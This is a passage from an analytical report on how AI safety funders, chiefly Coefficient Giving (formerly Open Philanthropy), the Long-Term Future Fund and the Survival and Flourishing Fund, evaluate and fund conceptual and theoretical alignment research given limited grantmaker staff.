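Two of these four areas had a dagger, compared with one of the other 17. But Open Philanthropy was quite keen on mathematical research about neural networks. The starred area addresses the same problem as the Alignment Research Center's work on estimating a network's average output without sampling, and Open Philanthropy recommended it particularly to people with strong theoretical backgrounds. It was mostly reluctant to support philosophical research, such as work on the nature of agency, and entirely new approaches to superintelligence.

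Open Philanthropy gave two reasons. The first was doubt about the work. It thought research on agency had historically had "an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability", and that moonshots had failed to make clear progress. The second was a shortage of evaluators, since in both cases "we may lack the expertise to distinguish useful proposals from off-target proposals". Open Philanthropy did not say how much weight it gave each reason, and it may not have known.

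The second reason is unusually direct support for the claim that a lack of expert staff hurts conceptual work. Open Philanthropy also warned that its whole list was biased towards areas its evaluators knew and was not meant to rank the most important research.

Some criteria are also easier to apply than others. For a control evaluation, which tests whether safeguards would stop an AI that was trying to sabotage its developers, applicants had to describe the tasks, the safeguards and a strong team of attackers. A grantmaker can tell from a short proposal whether it includes all three. For conceptual work, applicants had to engage deeply with earlier arguments, and only someone who knows those arguments can recognise whether they have. The track record requirement is easier to check, but it favours established people in a field that has few of them.

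Open Philanthropy asked for proposals on the theory of inductive biases to include experiments where possible, first on simplified models and then on real language models. It thought that thorough experiments were usually more sensible than mathematics for answering questions about current models, and that theory was most useful where nobody could search through all the possible inputs or outputs. Hiring more people who held this view of research methods wouldn't have helped theorists much. However, asking for experiments also lets a grantmaker who knows little theory judge part of a theory proposal.

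Other researchers disagreed about the list. One commenter regretted how little of it was about building AI systems that do what their developers intend, but didn't expect much from the moonshots either. Another wanted more people to work on projects like the moonshots, so a funder that consulted both would still have had to make its own judgment.

Open Philanthropy saved staff time by telling conceptual researchers to apply under another heading if they could, but this also made the results of the call harder to interpret. If few good conceptual proposals arrived, it is unclear how many researchers had nothing to propose and how many applied under another heading.

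For moonshots, Open Philanthropy expected to consider planning grants of three or six months, during which an applicant would write up the idea, talk to advisors and look for partners. This is sensible for proposals that nobody can judge from 300 words, but someone still has to decide whether the longer version is good.

### Three grantmakers and more than $130 million

Coefficient Giving had three technical grantmakers by November 2025. At about the same time, Mendel put its technical grants for the year at over $140 million, slightly above its forecast.

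| Period | Technical grants | Grantmakers | Grants per grantmaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, to mid-October | About $25 million | 1 | About $25 million |
| 2024 | $40 million | 1 or 2 | $20 million to $40 million |
| 2025 (expected) | Over $130 million | 3 | Over $43 million |

The team's size in 2024 is uncertain. Mendel's claim that headcount tripled implies that the team started with one person, but Cotra and Nadeau were both on it in late 2023. If the team had one person, grants grew almost exactly in line with staff. If it had two, the amount granted per person also roughly doubled by 2025, and hiring explains only part of the growth.

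These figures are more consistent with a staff shortage limiting grants than those for 2022 and 2023, when giving rose even though the team had shrunk. But in 2025, besides hiring, the funder spent significantly more across all its programmes, and the new call for proposals attracted many more applicants.

At 2,000 working hours a year, $43 million comes to about $21,700 an hour. A 60-hour investigation of a $100,000 theory grant would take as long as the average grantmaker took to recommend $1.3 million in grants. Large grants raise this average, as they did Cotra's, but it still gives a fair idea of the pressure on the three grantmakers. Coefficient said it had to "aggressively triage" promising proposals, which means setting some aside without a proper investigation.

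In the same post, Coefficient Giving said it expected to rely heavily on its grantmakers' inside views about individual grants and often about entire research agendas. With a staff of three, an agenda that none of them understands is at a disadvantage, even if many outside experts admire it. Relying on inside views also gives each new grantmaker a lot of freedom. Mendel wrote that when the team isn't funding something, it is often because nobody has had time to think about it or has the expertise to pick out the good proposals, and that a new recruit who cared about the subject could probably change this.

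Mendel's own career comes closest to testing that. He joined in late 2024, having spent most of his time until then on what he calls "wacky theory math ideas". The colleague who credited him with more grants in theory and interpretability also said that he had improved the parts of the 2025 call about those subjects, and that these parts attracted better proposals than the colleague's own versions would have. By this account, Mendel also brought about projects that the colleague wouldn't have thought of, and he funded dozens of projects, many by capable researchers who would not otherwise have worked on AI safety.

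If that is right, theory proposals seemed scarce partly because too few people could ask for them. But the colleague was helping to recruit, and discussed theory and interpretability together.

More grantmakers like Mendel would be hard to recruit. Open Philanthropy told him when it made its offer that he was the only candidate left and that it had nobody else to ask if he declined. The team hoped to hire three or four more grantmakers after the November 2025 advertisement. Coefficient offered up to about $287,000 for the most senior post, and more for exceptional candidates. But Mendel, like Muehlhauser two years earlier, thought that good researchers mostly preferred to stay in research.

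### Counting the theory grants

If a shortage of expert evaluators had been holding theory back, theory's share of technical grants should have risen once the team grew and included someone who knew the subject. The public record is too incomplete to show whether it did, but a partial count can at least show how much is missing.

A grant counts as theoretical or conceptual if its title or public description gives theory, mathematics or conceptual analysis as the main activity and AI safety as the purpose. Grants for interpretability, benchmarks or training programmes don't count. Grants for both theory and experiments go in a separate row.

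| Source | Grants that count | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 call | None of the 24 named recipients has a theory heading | $0 of $16.6 million |
| 2023 benchmark call | None eligible | $0 of $25 million |
| Database, mid-2025 | University of Texas at Austin, AI safety and computational complexity theory | $1,650,000 |
| Database, date uncertain | Timaeus, two grants for work based on singular learning theory | $1,557,000 |
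| Database, mixed | Samet Oymak, "empirical and theoretical" research on AI control and oversight | $100,000 |

Computational complexity theory studies how much computation a problem requires. Open Philanthropy lists the Texas grant among its grants on risks from advanced AI. Timaeus uses singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, to study how training data and a model's design affect how it behaves in new situations. Open Philanthropy recommended the money for Timaeus's operating expenses, some of which presumably pay for experiments, so counting all of it as theory probably overstates the spending on theory. Open Philanthropy describes Oymak's research as both empirical and theoretical, so that grant can't sensibly go under either heading.

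The Texas grant is about 1.3% of $130 million, and the three grants together total $3.3 million, or 2.5%. These are minimum figures because they come from a few database entries, not a full list for the year. A couple of missing grants could double them.

The absence of theory grants under the two earlier calls is also limited evidence, because both calls were for empirical work, so it mostly confirms that the funder kept to its own rules. Even under those calls, a grant's heading can be misleading about the work it covers. David McAllester, who received money for measuring and forecasting risks, is well known for work on the theory of machine learning, and the list of names does not include what he proposed to do.

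The starting date matters even more. Compared with the calls of 2021 and 2023, funding for theory rose from nothing to a few million dollars. But in 2020 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $7.7 million over two years, or about $3.85 million a year, which is more than all the grants in the table combined. Compared with 2020, known grants to theory fell, even though total technical funding grew enormously.

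Open Philanthropy published the recipients of the 2021 call by research direction but does not appear to have done the same for the 2025 call. The database lists each grant's title, recipient, programme, amount and date, but has no field for the type of research. Only some grant descriptions, such as the one for Carnegie Mellon, name the call that led to the grant. General support for an organisation may pay for both theorists and experimenters, and new grants can take months to appear in the database.

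Some money also reaches researchers through other organisations. FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, has given grants to academics and independent researchers from a $12 million grant by Open Philanthropy. According to its *Grantmaking* page, FAR.AI could consider only researchers nominated by experts with strong track records, because of its "limited evaluation capacity". A count of Open Philanthropy's direct grants would not include any theorists FAR.AI supported.

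The most useful figures would be the number of expressions of interest in each of the 21 areas, how many led to an invitation to submit a full proposal, and how many of those led to grants. Together with the reasons for rejections, they would help distinguish the effects of a shortage of evaluators from those of doubt about the work. Coefficient could probably compile these figures from its records without naming applicants.

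## Coefficient Giving's shortage of grantmakers in 2026

In spring 2026 Coefficient Giving set out to hire at least ten grantmakers and senior generalists. It wrote in its announcement that it was short of people rather than money, and had more promising opportunities than it could evaluate. Applications were originally due on 17 May. On 13 May Luke Muehlhauser, who leads its AI governance team and posts as lukeprog, published *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. He mentioned that Coefficient had moved the deadline to 24 May because too few people had applied.

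Muehlhauser wrote that dozens of philanthropists hoped to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance over the next several years, and that they depended on a tiny number of people to find and vet projects. When a strong candidate turned down a job at Coefficient, it often hired nobody instead. With one fewer grantmaker, the millions of dollars that person would have granted usually went unspent for another year.

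Hazell, who left Muehlhauser's team in early 2026, regularly saw it reject proposals that plausibly met the funding bar, or leave them waiting too long, mostly because nobody had time to evaluate them properly. This is fairly direct evidence that the shortage cost applicants money, although the team funded governance and policy, not alignment research.

### Reconciling the figures

In its job listing *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists* (GCR stands for global catastrophic risks), Coefficient Giving expected to grant around $1 billion in 2026 across AI and biosecurity. Muehlhauser forecast about the same sum for AI alone. Biosecurity is a small enough part of the total that both could be true after rounding.

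Muehlhauser's version has held up better. Around September, Coefficient Giving's president, Emily Oehlsen, reported in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that biosecurity grants had totaled more than $150 million so far that year. She counted these separately from AI grants, which she expected to pass $1 billion. Spending had also sped up since May. Coefficient committed $352 million to AI in August alone, more than the $351 million it committed in all of 2025. Oehlsen said these totals covered technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, so they may not include all of Muehlhauser's governance grants.

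The figures per grantmaker differ more. According to the listing, each grantmaker was responsible for more than $10 million a year on average. Muehlhauser told applicants that a new AI grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in grants in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million.

The lower figure is a minimum average for existing staff, including those on the biosecurity team. It roughly fits Coefficient's 2025 giving of $351 million for AI and $65 million for biosecurity, which would come to about $10 million per person across 40 people. The higher figure is a forecast for new AI grantmakers in a year when Coefficient expected to give far more, and it comes from someone trying to persuade people to apply. Neither figure measures how much less Coefficient would have granted without the extra person, because colleagues might have made the largest grants anyway.

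### The technical team was not recruiting

The hiring round covered AI governance, special projects for short timelines (the possibility that transformative AI arrives within a few years), capacity building, biosecurity, and the executive team that oversees them. It didn't include the technical AI safety team, which makes most of the grants relevant to this report. Most of the roles did not require technical expertise, and Coefficient told applicants they didn't need to be able to replicate a technical paper. The governance team wanted some people with a background in machine learning or hardware, but for work on policy and information security.

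The post is therefore good evidence that Coefficient was short of grantmakers in general, but weaker evidence about alignment research than its title suggests. The evidence about technical evaluation comes from the technical team's separate round in November 2025, when the team had three grantmakers.

Coefficient also had many applicants. A disappointed commenter posted what they said was Coefficient's rejection email, according to which there were over 1,500 applications. Ten hires from 1,500 applicants would be one in 150, and the commenter took this as proof that the bottleneck was imaginary. But many people may have applied in the last few days, and Muehlhauser had already explained under *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that rounds often ended with too few candidates above Coefficient's bar. He said one reason for keeping the bar high was that managers had little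 time. Another commenter replied that Coefficient should then hire more managers.

That is a reasonable reply, and Coefficient was also recruiting at senior levels. But if a new grantmaker gives out $30 million that would otherwise go unspent, Coefficient should accept a lot of risk in hiring one. Its caution makes more sense if a weak grantmaker would waste much of the money, or if Coefficient can spend unused money well the following year.

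### Why active grantmaking takes more time

The new staff were to spend much of their time on active grantmaking. Muehlhauser had explained the need for it in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* (2025). He wrote that most activities that would help the world handle transformative AI had no significant project behind them, mainly because funders did not receive promising applications.

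In active grantmaking, the grantmaker has to supply the plan, the budget and somebody who wants to do the work, all of which would normally come with an application. The best founder probably has a good job already and may not want to leave it, so the attempt can fail after weeks of work. Hazell warned that active grantmaking is often so poorly defined that it is easy to make no progress.

Suppose a funder spends 100 hours on each attempt to start an organisation, and one in three attempts produces an organisation that receives $2 million. The funder then spends an average of 300 hours per grant and grants about $6,700 per hour. If renewing a $2 million grant takes 20 hours, the funder grants $100,000 per hour. For an hour spent on either to be equally valuable, the new organisation must produce 15 times as much surplus value per dollar as the renewal. If the new organisation later receives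 two $2 million renewals at 20 hours each, its rate rises to about $17,600 per hour, and it must produce about 5.7 times as much surplus value per dollar.

It might well produce that much, because an established organisation could often have found the money elsewhere, whereas the new one wouldn't otherwise exist. Muehlhauser reported strong success so far, much of it with founders from outside his colleagues' immediate networks. Hazell was similarly positive but said many of the most impressive successes he knew of were too sensitive to describe. Outsiders therefore have to take much of this on trust. One commenter on Muehlhauser's post, who had some field-building experience, expected active grantmaking to be very hard and wanted much more evidence before joining Coefficient to do it.

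Coefficient Giving closed its request for proposals on AI governance on 25 January 2026, explaining that it wanted to move staff towards finding and filling critical gaps itself. It had originally hoped to keep the call open indefinitely and reply to most applicants within a week. The call covered six subjects, all in governance, so closing it did not directly cut off funding for alignment theorists. But it removed one way to get funding for other conceptual work, such as research on how AI might cause a catastrophe and how quickly it might improve.

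By November 2025, the technical team's own call for proposals, a more useful route to funding for theorists, had closed. Coefficient Giving listed reopening it among the things that more staff would make possible.

### What this means for conceptual research

None of Muehlhauser's examples of missing projects is conceptual alignment research. In May he wanted a credible scorecard for AI companies, more specialised outside auditors, and better technology for checking compliance with international agreements and for monitoring models' written reasoning. His December list included information security, incident reporting, and policy work in neglected countries. The closest example was better model specifications, which describe how a company wants its AI to behave. Writing one raises philosophical questions about what an AI should value, but it doesn't require a theory of how to make an AI hold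 those values.

Muehlhauser leads the governance team, so his lists are weak evidence of what the technical team would choose. But active grantmaking may suit theory poorly whichever team does it. A grantmaker can see that nobody audits a kind of AI system, and can describe an organisation that would. It is much harder to notice a missing theorem, or to recruit someone to develop an idea that nobody has had yet.

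A funder can get round this by funding an institution and letting its researchers choose the problems. Coefficient did so twice in 2026. It approved its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million, for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, who co-proposed AI debate in 2018. It also approved an initial $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medallist, set up an institute to encourage other top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

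Tsimerman's grant alone is about three times the $3.3 million of theory grants in the partial count for earlier years. It is unclear how much of Resolution's grant will pay for theory, because Oehlsen describes Resolution's work only as "rigorous alignment research". If a quarter of it went to theory, the two grants would provide $50 million for theory, or about 5% of $1 billion. That would be at least a respectable share, although these two grants could make 2026 look better than a typical year.

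Oehlsen reports that Coefficient approved the Tsimerman grant 12 days after the first conversation. Even if one grantmaker had worked on nothing else for nine working days, that would be about 72 hours, or nearly $140,000 granted per hour. Dewey spent about 100 hours on MIRI before a grant of $500,000. So theory doesn't always take long to fund. Coefficient could move quickly because Tsimerman's mathematical ability was beyond doubt, and because it was funding an institute and so didn't have to evaluate particular theorems. It left the harder judgement of which mathematics would make AI safer largely to the institute.

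An unknown theorist with an unusual idea gains much less from this. Because the technical call has closed, they have to get a grantmaker's attention some other way or persuade one of the new institutions to take them on. The move to active grantmaking and very large grants seems to help conceptual research led by famous people and hurt research that nobody with a reputation will vouch for.

### Scott Alexander's objection

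The blogger Scott Alexander, who has occasionally evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, replied to Muehlhauser that he couldn't see how all of this fit together.

Alexander first discussed hiring. He had earlier asked Hazell why Coefficient couldn't employ some of the many bright young people who want to work for charities of this sort. Hazell answered that it mostly lacked relatively senior people, with perhaps six or more years of work experience. Alexander wrote that, if so, Coefficient should say this in its advertisements, because otherwise thousands of capable people would put a lot of effort into applying, only to learn that it had never wanted them. He had stopped urging suitable friends to respond to such appeals.

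His larger objection was to Muehlhauser's claim that millions would go unspent for lack of a grantmaker. Alexander could immediately name five organisations (Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell) that could absorb an extra $10 million, and he thought they would do good with it even by Coefficient's standards. If he meant $10 million each, the five could have taken more than Muehlhauser expected a typical new hire to grant in a year.

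Alexander added that the Survival and Flourishing Fund hires temporary evaluators who spend a month or two looking into organisations like these and then move millions of dollars, largely on the common-sense grounds that a group seems good and needs money. He argued that if this works, it must be fairly easy, and Coefficient should be able to do it too. If it is too hard to do well in that time, he said, the fund is doing harm and should stop. He could not see how the fund could be doing good while Coefficient begged for grantmakers and all these organisations could still use more money.

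Muehlhauser disagreed with Hazell about seniority. His own team had hired several generalists straight from university, and they had granted large sums within 18 months. But Coefficient could only take on so many before it needed more experienced managers. Hazell then clarified that grantmakers needn't be senior, although senior people were much scarcer. On the money, Muehlhauser gave four reasons why a group that Coefficient admired might still be short:

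| Why the group still lacks money | What holds the money back | Would another grantmaker help? |
|---|---|---|
| It wants a wider range of donors, whose money is scarcer than Coefficient's | Donor diversity | Only by persuading or advising other donors |
| It could do some good with more money, but too little per dollar | Funding bar | No |
| It can now use more, but Coefficient funded it not long ago and can't recheck every grantee every few months | Staff time | Yes |
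| It is waiting for Coefficient to consider a renewal or a larger grant | Staff time | Yes |

He added that Alexander might not have heard about a large grant Coefficient had just approved. Another commenter noted that Coefficient had funded almost all of the five, mostly within the past year.

Two of the four reasons are about staff time, and Muehlhauser didn't say how common each reason was. The other two show that the original claim was too simple, because some good organisations would stay short of money however many grantmakers Coefficient hired. His best answer was probably a separate point, that most of the new staff time on his team would go into strategy and active grantmaking, whereas the Survival and Flourishing Fund, as far as he knew, almost entirely responds to applications. He also knew things about some of the fund's grantees that made him doubt them, and wondered whether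 evaluators with more time would have made the same choices.

Alexander's choice between "easy" and "harmful" leaves out a middle possibility, that a quick review finds grants that do good, but less per dollar than those Coefficient could make later. Whether Coefficient should copy the fund then depends on how much it loses by waiting. If a dollar does 20% less good next year than this year, a quick grant worth more than 80% of the bar is better than holding the money for a year to make a grant that meets the bar. Oehlsen later strengthened Alexander's case by arguing that money is worth more to organisations now than in two years, because they need time to hire and plan.

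The objection has little bearing on theory, though. Palisade, Apollo and METR are known for studying what AI models do, MATS trains researchers, and Tarbell supports journalism about AI. All five have public work that a sensible person can judge in a month or two. If Coefficient had taken Alexander's advice and funded them all at once, the only benefit to a theorist without such a record would have been that Coefficient's grantmakers might have had more time to read the theorist's work.

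### Faster decisions

Coefficient moved some way towards Alexander's position within months. According to Oehlsen, it shortened its investigations and removed steps that caused delays, especially for grants clearly above its funding bar. A typical grant now needs the active approval of only one person besides its main investigator. Coefficient also made much bigger grants, and its catastrophic-risk teams made most of all their grants over $20 million in 2026.

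These changes and larger grants probably explain more of the rise in spending than hiring does. Giving to AI nearly tripled in a year, and the staff recruited in spring can't have contributed much by August. So how many grants a funder can evaluate depends partly on how closely it chooses to examine each one. Oehlsen still said that limited staff time was the main thing keeping Coefficient from having more impact, and she expected to keep turning down good proposals.

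The new approval rule may help theoretical research, because a grantmaker who understands an obscure agenda now has fewer colleagues to persuade. Shorter investigations are more of a problem, since a proposal that takes 60 hours to understand will seem even harder to justify beside one that takes ten. And the quickest way to spend $1 billion is to expand organisations the funder already knows. Jake Mendel and Matt MacDermott recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, whose work is largely experimental.

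### New staff and new competitors

MacDermott is one of at least three grantmakers who joined the technical team in the first half of 2026. He came from the research group LawZero in January, according to Coefficient Giving's page on MacDermott. Aidan Ewart, an undergraduate who had held a research fellowship at Anthropic, joined the same month, according to its page on Ewart. Coefficient had planned to make offers from its November round only in February, so it probably recruited both outside that round. Erin Robertson, who had run an AI safety charity and studied mathematics and philosophy, joined in May, according to Coefficient Giving's page on Robertson. If nobody left, the team doubled to six. It also gained a chief of staff, Ben Bateman, who can take some work off the grantmakers. Coefficient does not appear to have announced the results of its spring round, and they can't be inferred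 from these moves.

The technical team also takes trainees through MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors. According to MATS's *Coefficient Giving*, fellows can investigate grants with a mentor, process incoming proposals, and draft sections of a future call for proposals. A mathematically trained fellow could help with theory by doing much of the reading for a section that would attract few applicants. But MATS promises each fellow at least one meeting a week with a mentor, so for the first few months a fellow may take up as much expert time as they save.

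Other funders are looking for the same people. The OpenAI Foundation, the charity connected to OpenAI, expects to invest at least $1 billion over a year, though this also covers medicine, jobs and community programmes. It is advertising for a first grantmaker in AI model safety (*Program Officer, AI Model Safety*), with at least three years in AI safety and "deep technical fluency". The salary is $220,000 to $300,000. Coefficient offered program officers $225,000 to $280,000 in its spring round, including a pension contribution, so neither has a decisive advantage on pay. The Foundation would fund alignment research, but its job description puts more weight on testing models and setting standards.

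More funders could help theorists, since one who fails to convince Coefficient can try elsewhere. But new funders increase the number of people able to judge a theory proposal only if they recruit from outside the existing group. Hazell left Coefficient for another funder, the Astralis Foundation, so his move did not add an experienced grantmaker to the field. Coefficient's own teams also compete with each other for staff, as Coefficient Giving's *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy* advertises grantmaking jobs on another new team.

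### Using AI to save staff time

Coefficient has also tried to use AI to help its staff get more done. Chris Webster, who works full-time on helping colleagues use AI, explains in *How We Use AI to Speed Up Our Work* (2026) that he trains staff, introduces tools and builds workflows because staff time is a key bottleneck. Using AI to summarise papers or draft routine documents could free hours for harder judgements while leaving funding decisions to people.

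Automated screening comes closer to a funding decision. In 2026 Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind, which *About Project Tailwind* describes as a call for founders of ambitious AI safety initiatives. Because of the number of submissions, Coefficient Giving automatically filters out those not directly related to catastrophic risks from AI, and it does not expect to answer everyone. This is a sensible way to remove irrelevant proposals, but it is riskier for abstract theory. The connection between a theorem and a catastrophe may be several steps long, and if a theorist explains it badly, the proposal could be filtered out before any expert reads it.

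Public research funders are testing more ambitious uses of AI. RoRI's *AI in Funding* describes an event at which Ben Steyn, who helps run the British government's unit for research on research, spoke about projects to test AI for rejecting applications early, reviewing them, and reviewing the reviews. Such tools will be easiest to check where human reviewers already agree, as they often do about poor applications. They would be much harder to check on conceptual alignment research, because a funder lacks trusted expert judgements to compare the AI's opinions with.

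## Small funders that use part-time or borrowed evaluators

Besides Coefficient Giving, several smaller funders with very few full-time grantmakers, or none, have supported conceptual alignment work. On the whole they haven't avoided it, which is evidence against the view that it takes a lot of expert time to judge.

### The Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) pools donations and makes small grants, many to individuals, for work on AI risk and other threats to humanity's long-term future. In early 2019 it had five managers, all volunteers with other jobs. They distributed $923,150 in their first round that year, including several grants to theorists.

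One manager recommended three people for "deconfusion" research, which tries to make vague concepts clear enough to reason about. Nikhil Kunapuli hoped to learn about safe exploration from how species keep producing mutations that rarely destroy them or their ecosystems. Anand Srinivasan wanted to prove what particular AI systems can and cannot represent internally. David Girardo was looking for the basic elements of hierarchical abstraction, using category theory, neuroscience, and other subjects.

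The manager gave nearly the same reasons each time, saying that the research directions were promising and that every conversation with the applicant had taught the manager a lot about AI safety. The manager had also founded a company with Srinivasan, and a MIRI researcher had recommended Girardo. The fund said that researchers at MIRI would later assess the quality of all three people's work.

Oliver Habryka, another manager, explained a fourth grant in more detail. Alex Turner, a PhD student, wanted to spend less time teaching and more time on a mathematical measure of how much an AI changes its surroundings. Developers with a good measure might be able to build a paperclip-making AI that stops after a few thousand paperclips. Habryka doubted that such measures would help much with what he considered the core problems of alignment. He recommended the grant because he admired the way Turner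 worked and because researchers he trusted were excited about the results. He thought he would have given less or nothing without their endorsement. He said he didn't spend enough time on alignment research to put much weight on his own opinion here.

Applicants whom nobody could vouch for were less likely to be funded. Habryka said he turned down some applicants that year whose plans seemed good because he had no way of assessing the applicants themselves in the time available. He thought this probably explained why the grants went disproportionately to people the managers already knew.

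A reader objected that the fund shouldn't appoint managers who lacked the time to vet strangers. Habryka replied that vetting a stranger takes at least five more hours of interviews and reference checks, and often ten, and that without it he would expect the average grant to do more harm than good. He estimated that vetting the whole round this way would have added 250 to 500 hours to the roughly 80 hours of overhead it already required, all within about a month. He said that very few people had a good record of judgement in this field, and that most of them held other full-time jobs.

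His estimate covers any project that needs skill, including experiments. Most of the extra hours would go to vetting the person. For an unknown theorist, someone would also have had to judge whether the idea was good.

### Nine hundred applications and one and a half people

Asya Bergal, who would soon be making technical grants at Open Philanthropy as well, became the LTFF's chair in February 2021. She replaced its three annual rounds with a form that anyone could fill in at any time. Bergal (2023), in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, gives the figures for applications, grants and money:

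| | 2020 | March 2022 to March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 211 | 878 |
| Grants | 34 | 263 |
| Total | $1.3 million | $9.1 million |
| Grants as a share of applications | 16% | 30% |
| Average grant | $38,000 | $35,000 |

Managers generally worked between three and ten hours a week. Habryka put the fund's staff at around 1.5 full-time equivalents for about 250 grants a year, in a public question session that Linchuan Zhang, one of the managers, opened on 30 August 2023. At 2,000 hours per full-time equivalent, that is 3,000 hours a year, or about 3.4 hours for each application, funded or not. The fund would have needed 26 full-time staff to give every application the 60 hours assumed for the hypothetical conceptual grant.

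So the fund wasn't reviewing applications in anything like the way Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI. Despite the overload, it approved nearly twice the share of applications that it had in 2020, perhaps because the applications were better or because it had more money. Bergal saw no particular reason to think its decisions had gotten worse.

But applicants waited a median of 29 days for a response, and a mean of 54. Usually only one manager reviewed an application before Bergal gave it a second look, and she thought the fund had changed from a "lively epistemic forum" into a "solitary grantmaking machine". A manager sceptical of a theoretical proposal was now less likely to hear from a colleague who understood it.

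Bergal had particular trouble hiring people who knew technical alignment, since they generally preferred to do research. She wasn't convinced they should do otherwise, which made her a poor recruiter. Hiring less expert managers hadn't helped, because they sometimes wanted to reject a grant she thought very good or missed a serious drawback. She couldn't tell which of their summaries to trust, so she ended up reading the applications herself. When the fund looked for her successor, Zhang's top priority was deep technical knowledge, especially of alignment. He thought the chair didn't need to be a top scientist, but feared that a mediocre or non-technical chair would unintentionally set the research agenda.

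By then the LTFF was short of money as well. EA Funds (2023), which runs it, estimated that the LTFF could give $1 million a month to projects above its funding bar, but expected it to have only about $360,000 a month. Two thirds of that would come from Open Philanthropy, which had promised to add $2 for every $1 from other donors. With more managers, the fund could have chosen better grants or replied sooner, but it couldn't have given more money in total.

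Open Philanthropy had the opposite problem that year: it had money to spend but only one technical grantmaker. When it was suggested that Open Philanthropy pay for the LTFF's unfunded grants, Habryka replied that it wasn't set up to handle so many small grants and was especially short of people for alignment, the subject of most of the grants he was excited about. Open Philanthropy could more easily have given the money through the LTFF, but both funders were trying to become less dependent on each other.

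In August 2026 the LTFF's managers decided to step back and close the fund. According to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026), about $2.8 million of the remaining money will go to existing applicants and other projects in the fund's area, and about $0.9 million to a new Transformative AI Fund. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* puts the LTFF's final grant round in late 2026.

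The new fund, under Lowe Lundin, takes applications from individuals as well as organisations. EA Funds promises quick replies and quarterly reports on what it supports and why. The new fund's starting money would pay for fewer than 30 grants of the LTFF's usual size. Some of the former managers plan to keep making grants part-time through two other programmes, the AI Risk Mitigation Fund and Lightcone Commons, so a theorist who already knows them may not notice much difference.

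### The same people at several funders

Bergal joined Open Philanthropy in April 2021, two months after she became the LTFF's chair, and held both positions until 2023. Her supervisor at Open Philanthropy, Claire Zabel, also sat on the board of the charity that housed EA Funds and regularly advised its head.

This made the LTFF less useful as a second opinion. A theorist turned down by Open Philanthropy could apply to the LTFF, but the same person might read the application, or someone who deferred to Open Philanthropy. EA Funds reported that some fund managers thought they should give Open Philanthropy's views more weight than either the head of EA Funds or the Open Philanthropy grantmaker responsible for EA Funds thought necessary. A former manager commented on Bergal's post that new organisations with large budgets and unfamiliar theories of how to do good took especially long to evaluate.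 The LTFF was therefore more likely to fund individuals, and to rely on Open Philanthropy's opinion of a person or organisation.

The two funders overlapped only partly, though. Bergal estimated that only around 10% of the LTFF's higher-rated applicants had also applied to Open Philanthropy's programmes. Most of the LTFF's money came from donors other than Open Philanthropy. The LTFF reached many people whom Open Philanthropy would never have considered, even if some of the same judgement informed both funders' decisions.

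Other people have also worked with several funders. Adam Gleave managed grants for the LTFF, later recommended them for Manifund, and runs FAR.AI, whose grants Open Philanthropy paid for. Habryka evaluated applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2021 while he was at the LTFF. A theorist who did not convince these two would have had fewer alternatives than the number of funders suggests.

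In 2023 EA Funds and Open Philanthropy decided to separate, and Bergal stepped down as chair. EA Funds wanted a wider range of views among funders and wanted people to feel freer to disagree with Open Philanthropy. But the separation meant that two funders short of expert staff could no longer share a staff member.

### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund turns opinions into grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) mainly advises Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, on his giving. Each year it recruits a new group of temporary evaluators, called recommenders. In *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) describes the process from his second time as a recommender.

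An applicant first needs quick "speculation grants" worth at least $10,000 from a separate group of evaluators, unless a recommender asks to consider the application anyway. The recommenders then read applications, interview some applicants, and discuss them in three or four three-hour meetings. For every applicant, each recommender enters estimates of how much good each additional amount of money would do. These estimates usually fall as the total grows, because the first $100,000 might pay for a researcher the group badly needs and the fifth $100,000 for a better office.

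Tallinn and any other funders then decide how much money each recommender will allocate. Software takes turns on the recommenders' behalf, each time giving $1,000 to the applicant for whom that recommender thinks the next dollar would do the most good, given what the others have already allocated. It continues until every budget is spent. An applicant who has already received a speculation grant gets only the amount by which the new total exceeds that grant.

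Suppose there are two recommenders, Alice and Bob, and the software hands out $100,000 at a time. Alice has $300,000 to allocate and Bob has $200,000. They value the first, second and third $100,000 for each applicant as follows:

| | Theory group | Testing group | Training programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 10, 6, 2 | 7, 5, 3 | 4, 3, 2 |
| Bob | 1, 0, 0 | 9, 7, 4 | 8, 5, 2 |

Alice gives her first $100,000 to the theory group (10), and Bob gives his to the testing group (9). Alice gives her next $100,000 to the theory group too (6), because Bob has already paid for the testing group's first $100,000 and she values its second at only 5. Bob then gives his last $100,000 to the training programme (8), and Alice gives hers to the testing group (5). The theory group ends up with $200,000, although Bob thinks it is nearly worthless.

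The theory group would have received $100,000 if the software had averaged the two recommenders' values and spent the same $500,000 in order of merit, and nothing if Tallinn had given Bob the whole budget. Mowshowitz concludes that an applicant mostly needs one or two strong supporters. This arrangement suits theory, which a few experts often admire and many others consider irrelevant. Open Philanthropy's committee, by contrast, averaged its members' proposals.

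The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes adding an artificial recommender, which had its own budget and used the average of everyone's values, and letting Tallinn adjust the final amounts. Some applicants received part of their money as a matching pledge, which SFF pays only if other donors give too.

### Twenty seconds for a first look

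SFF's recommenders have very little time for each applicant. Mowshowitz had well over 100 charities to consider in 2024. He read most applications once, followed a few links, and moved on if nothing stood out. He rarely gave even promising applicants more than a call of 30 to 60 minutes and a similar amount of additional time.

He felt most confident when someone he trusted worked on a project or vouched for it, or when he could verify an impressive achievement himself. He admitted that this favoured insiders and that he didn't know how to fix it. He also thought it was hard to back "a bunch of abstract math" on the chance that it would change the world, particularly when organisations had to keep justifying themselves to get more money.

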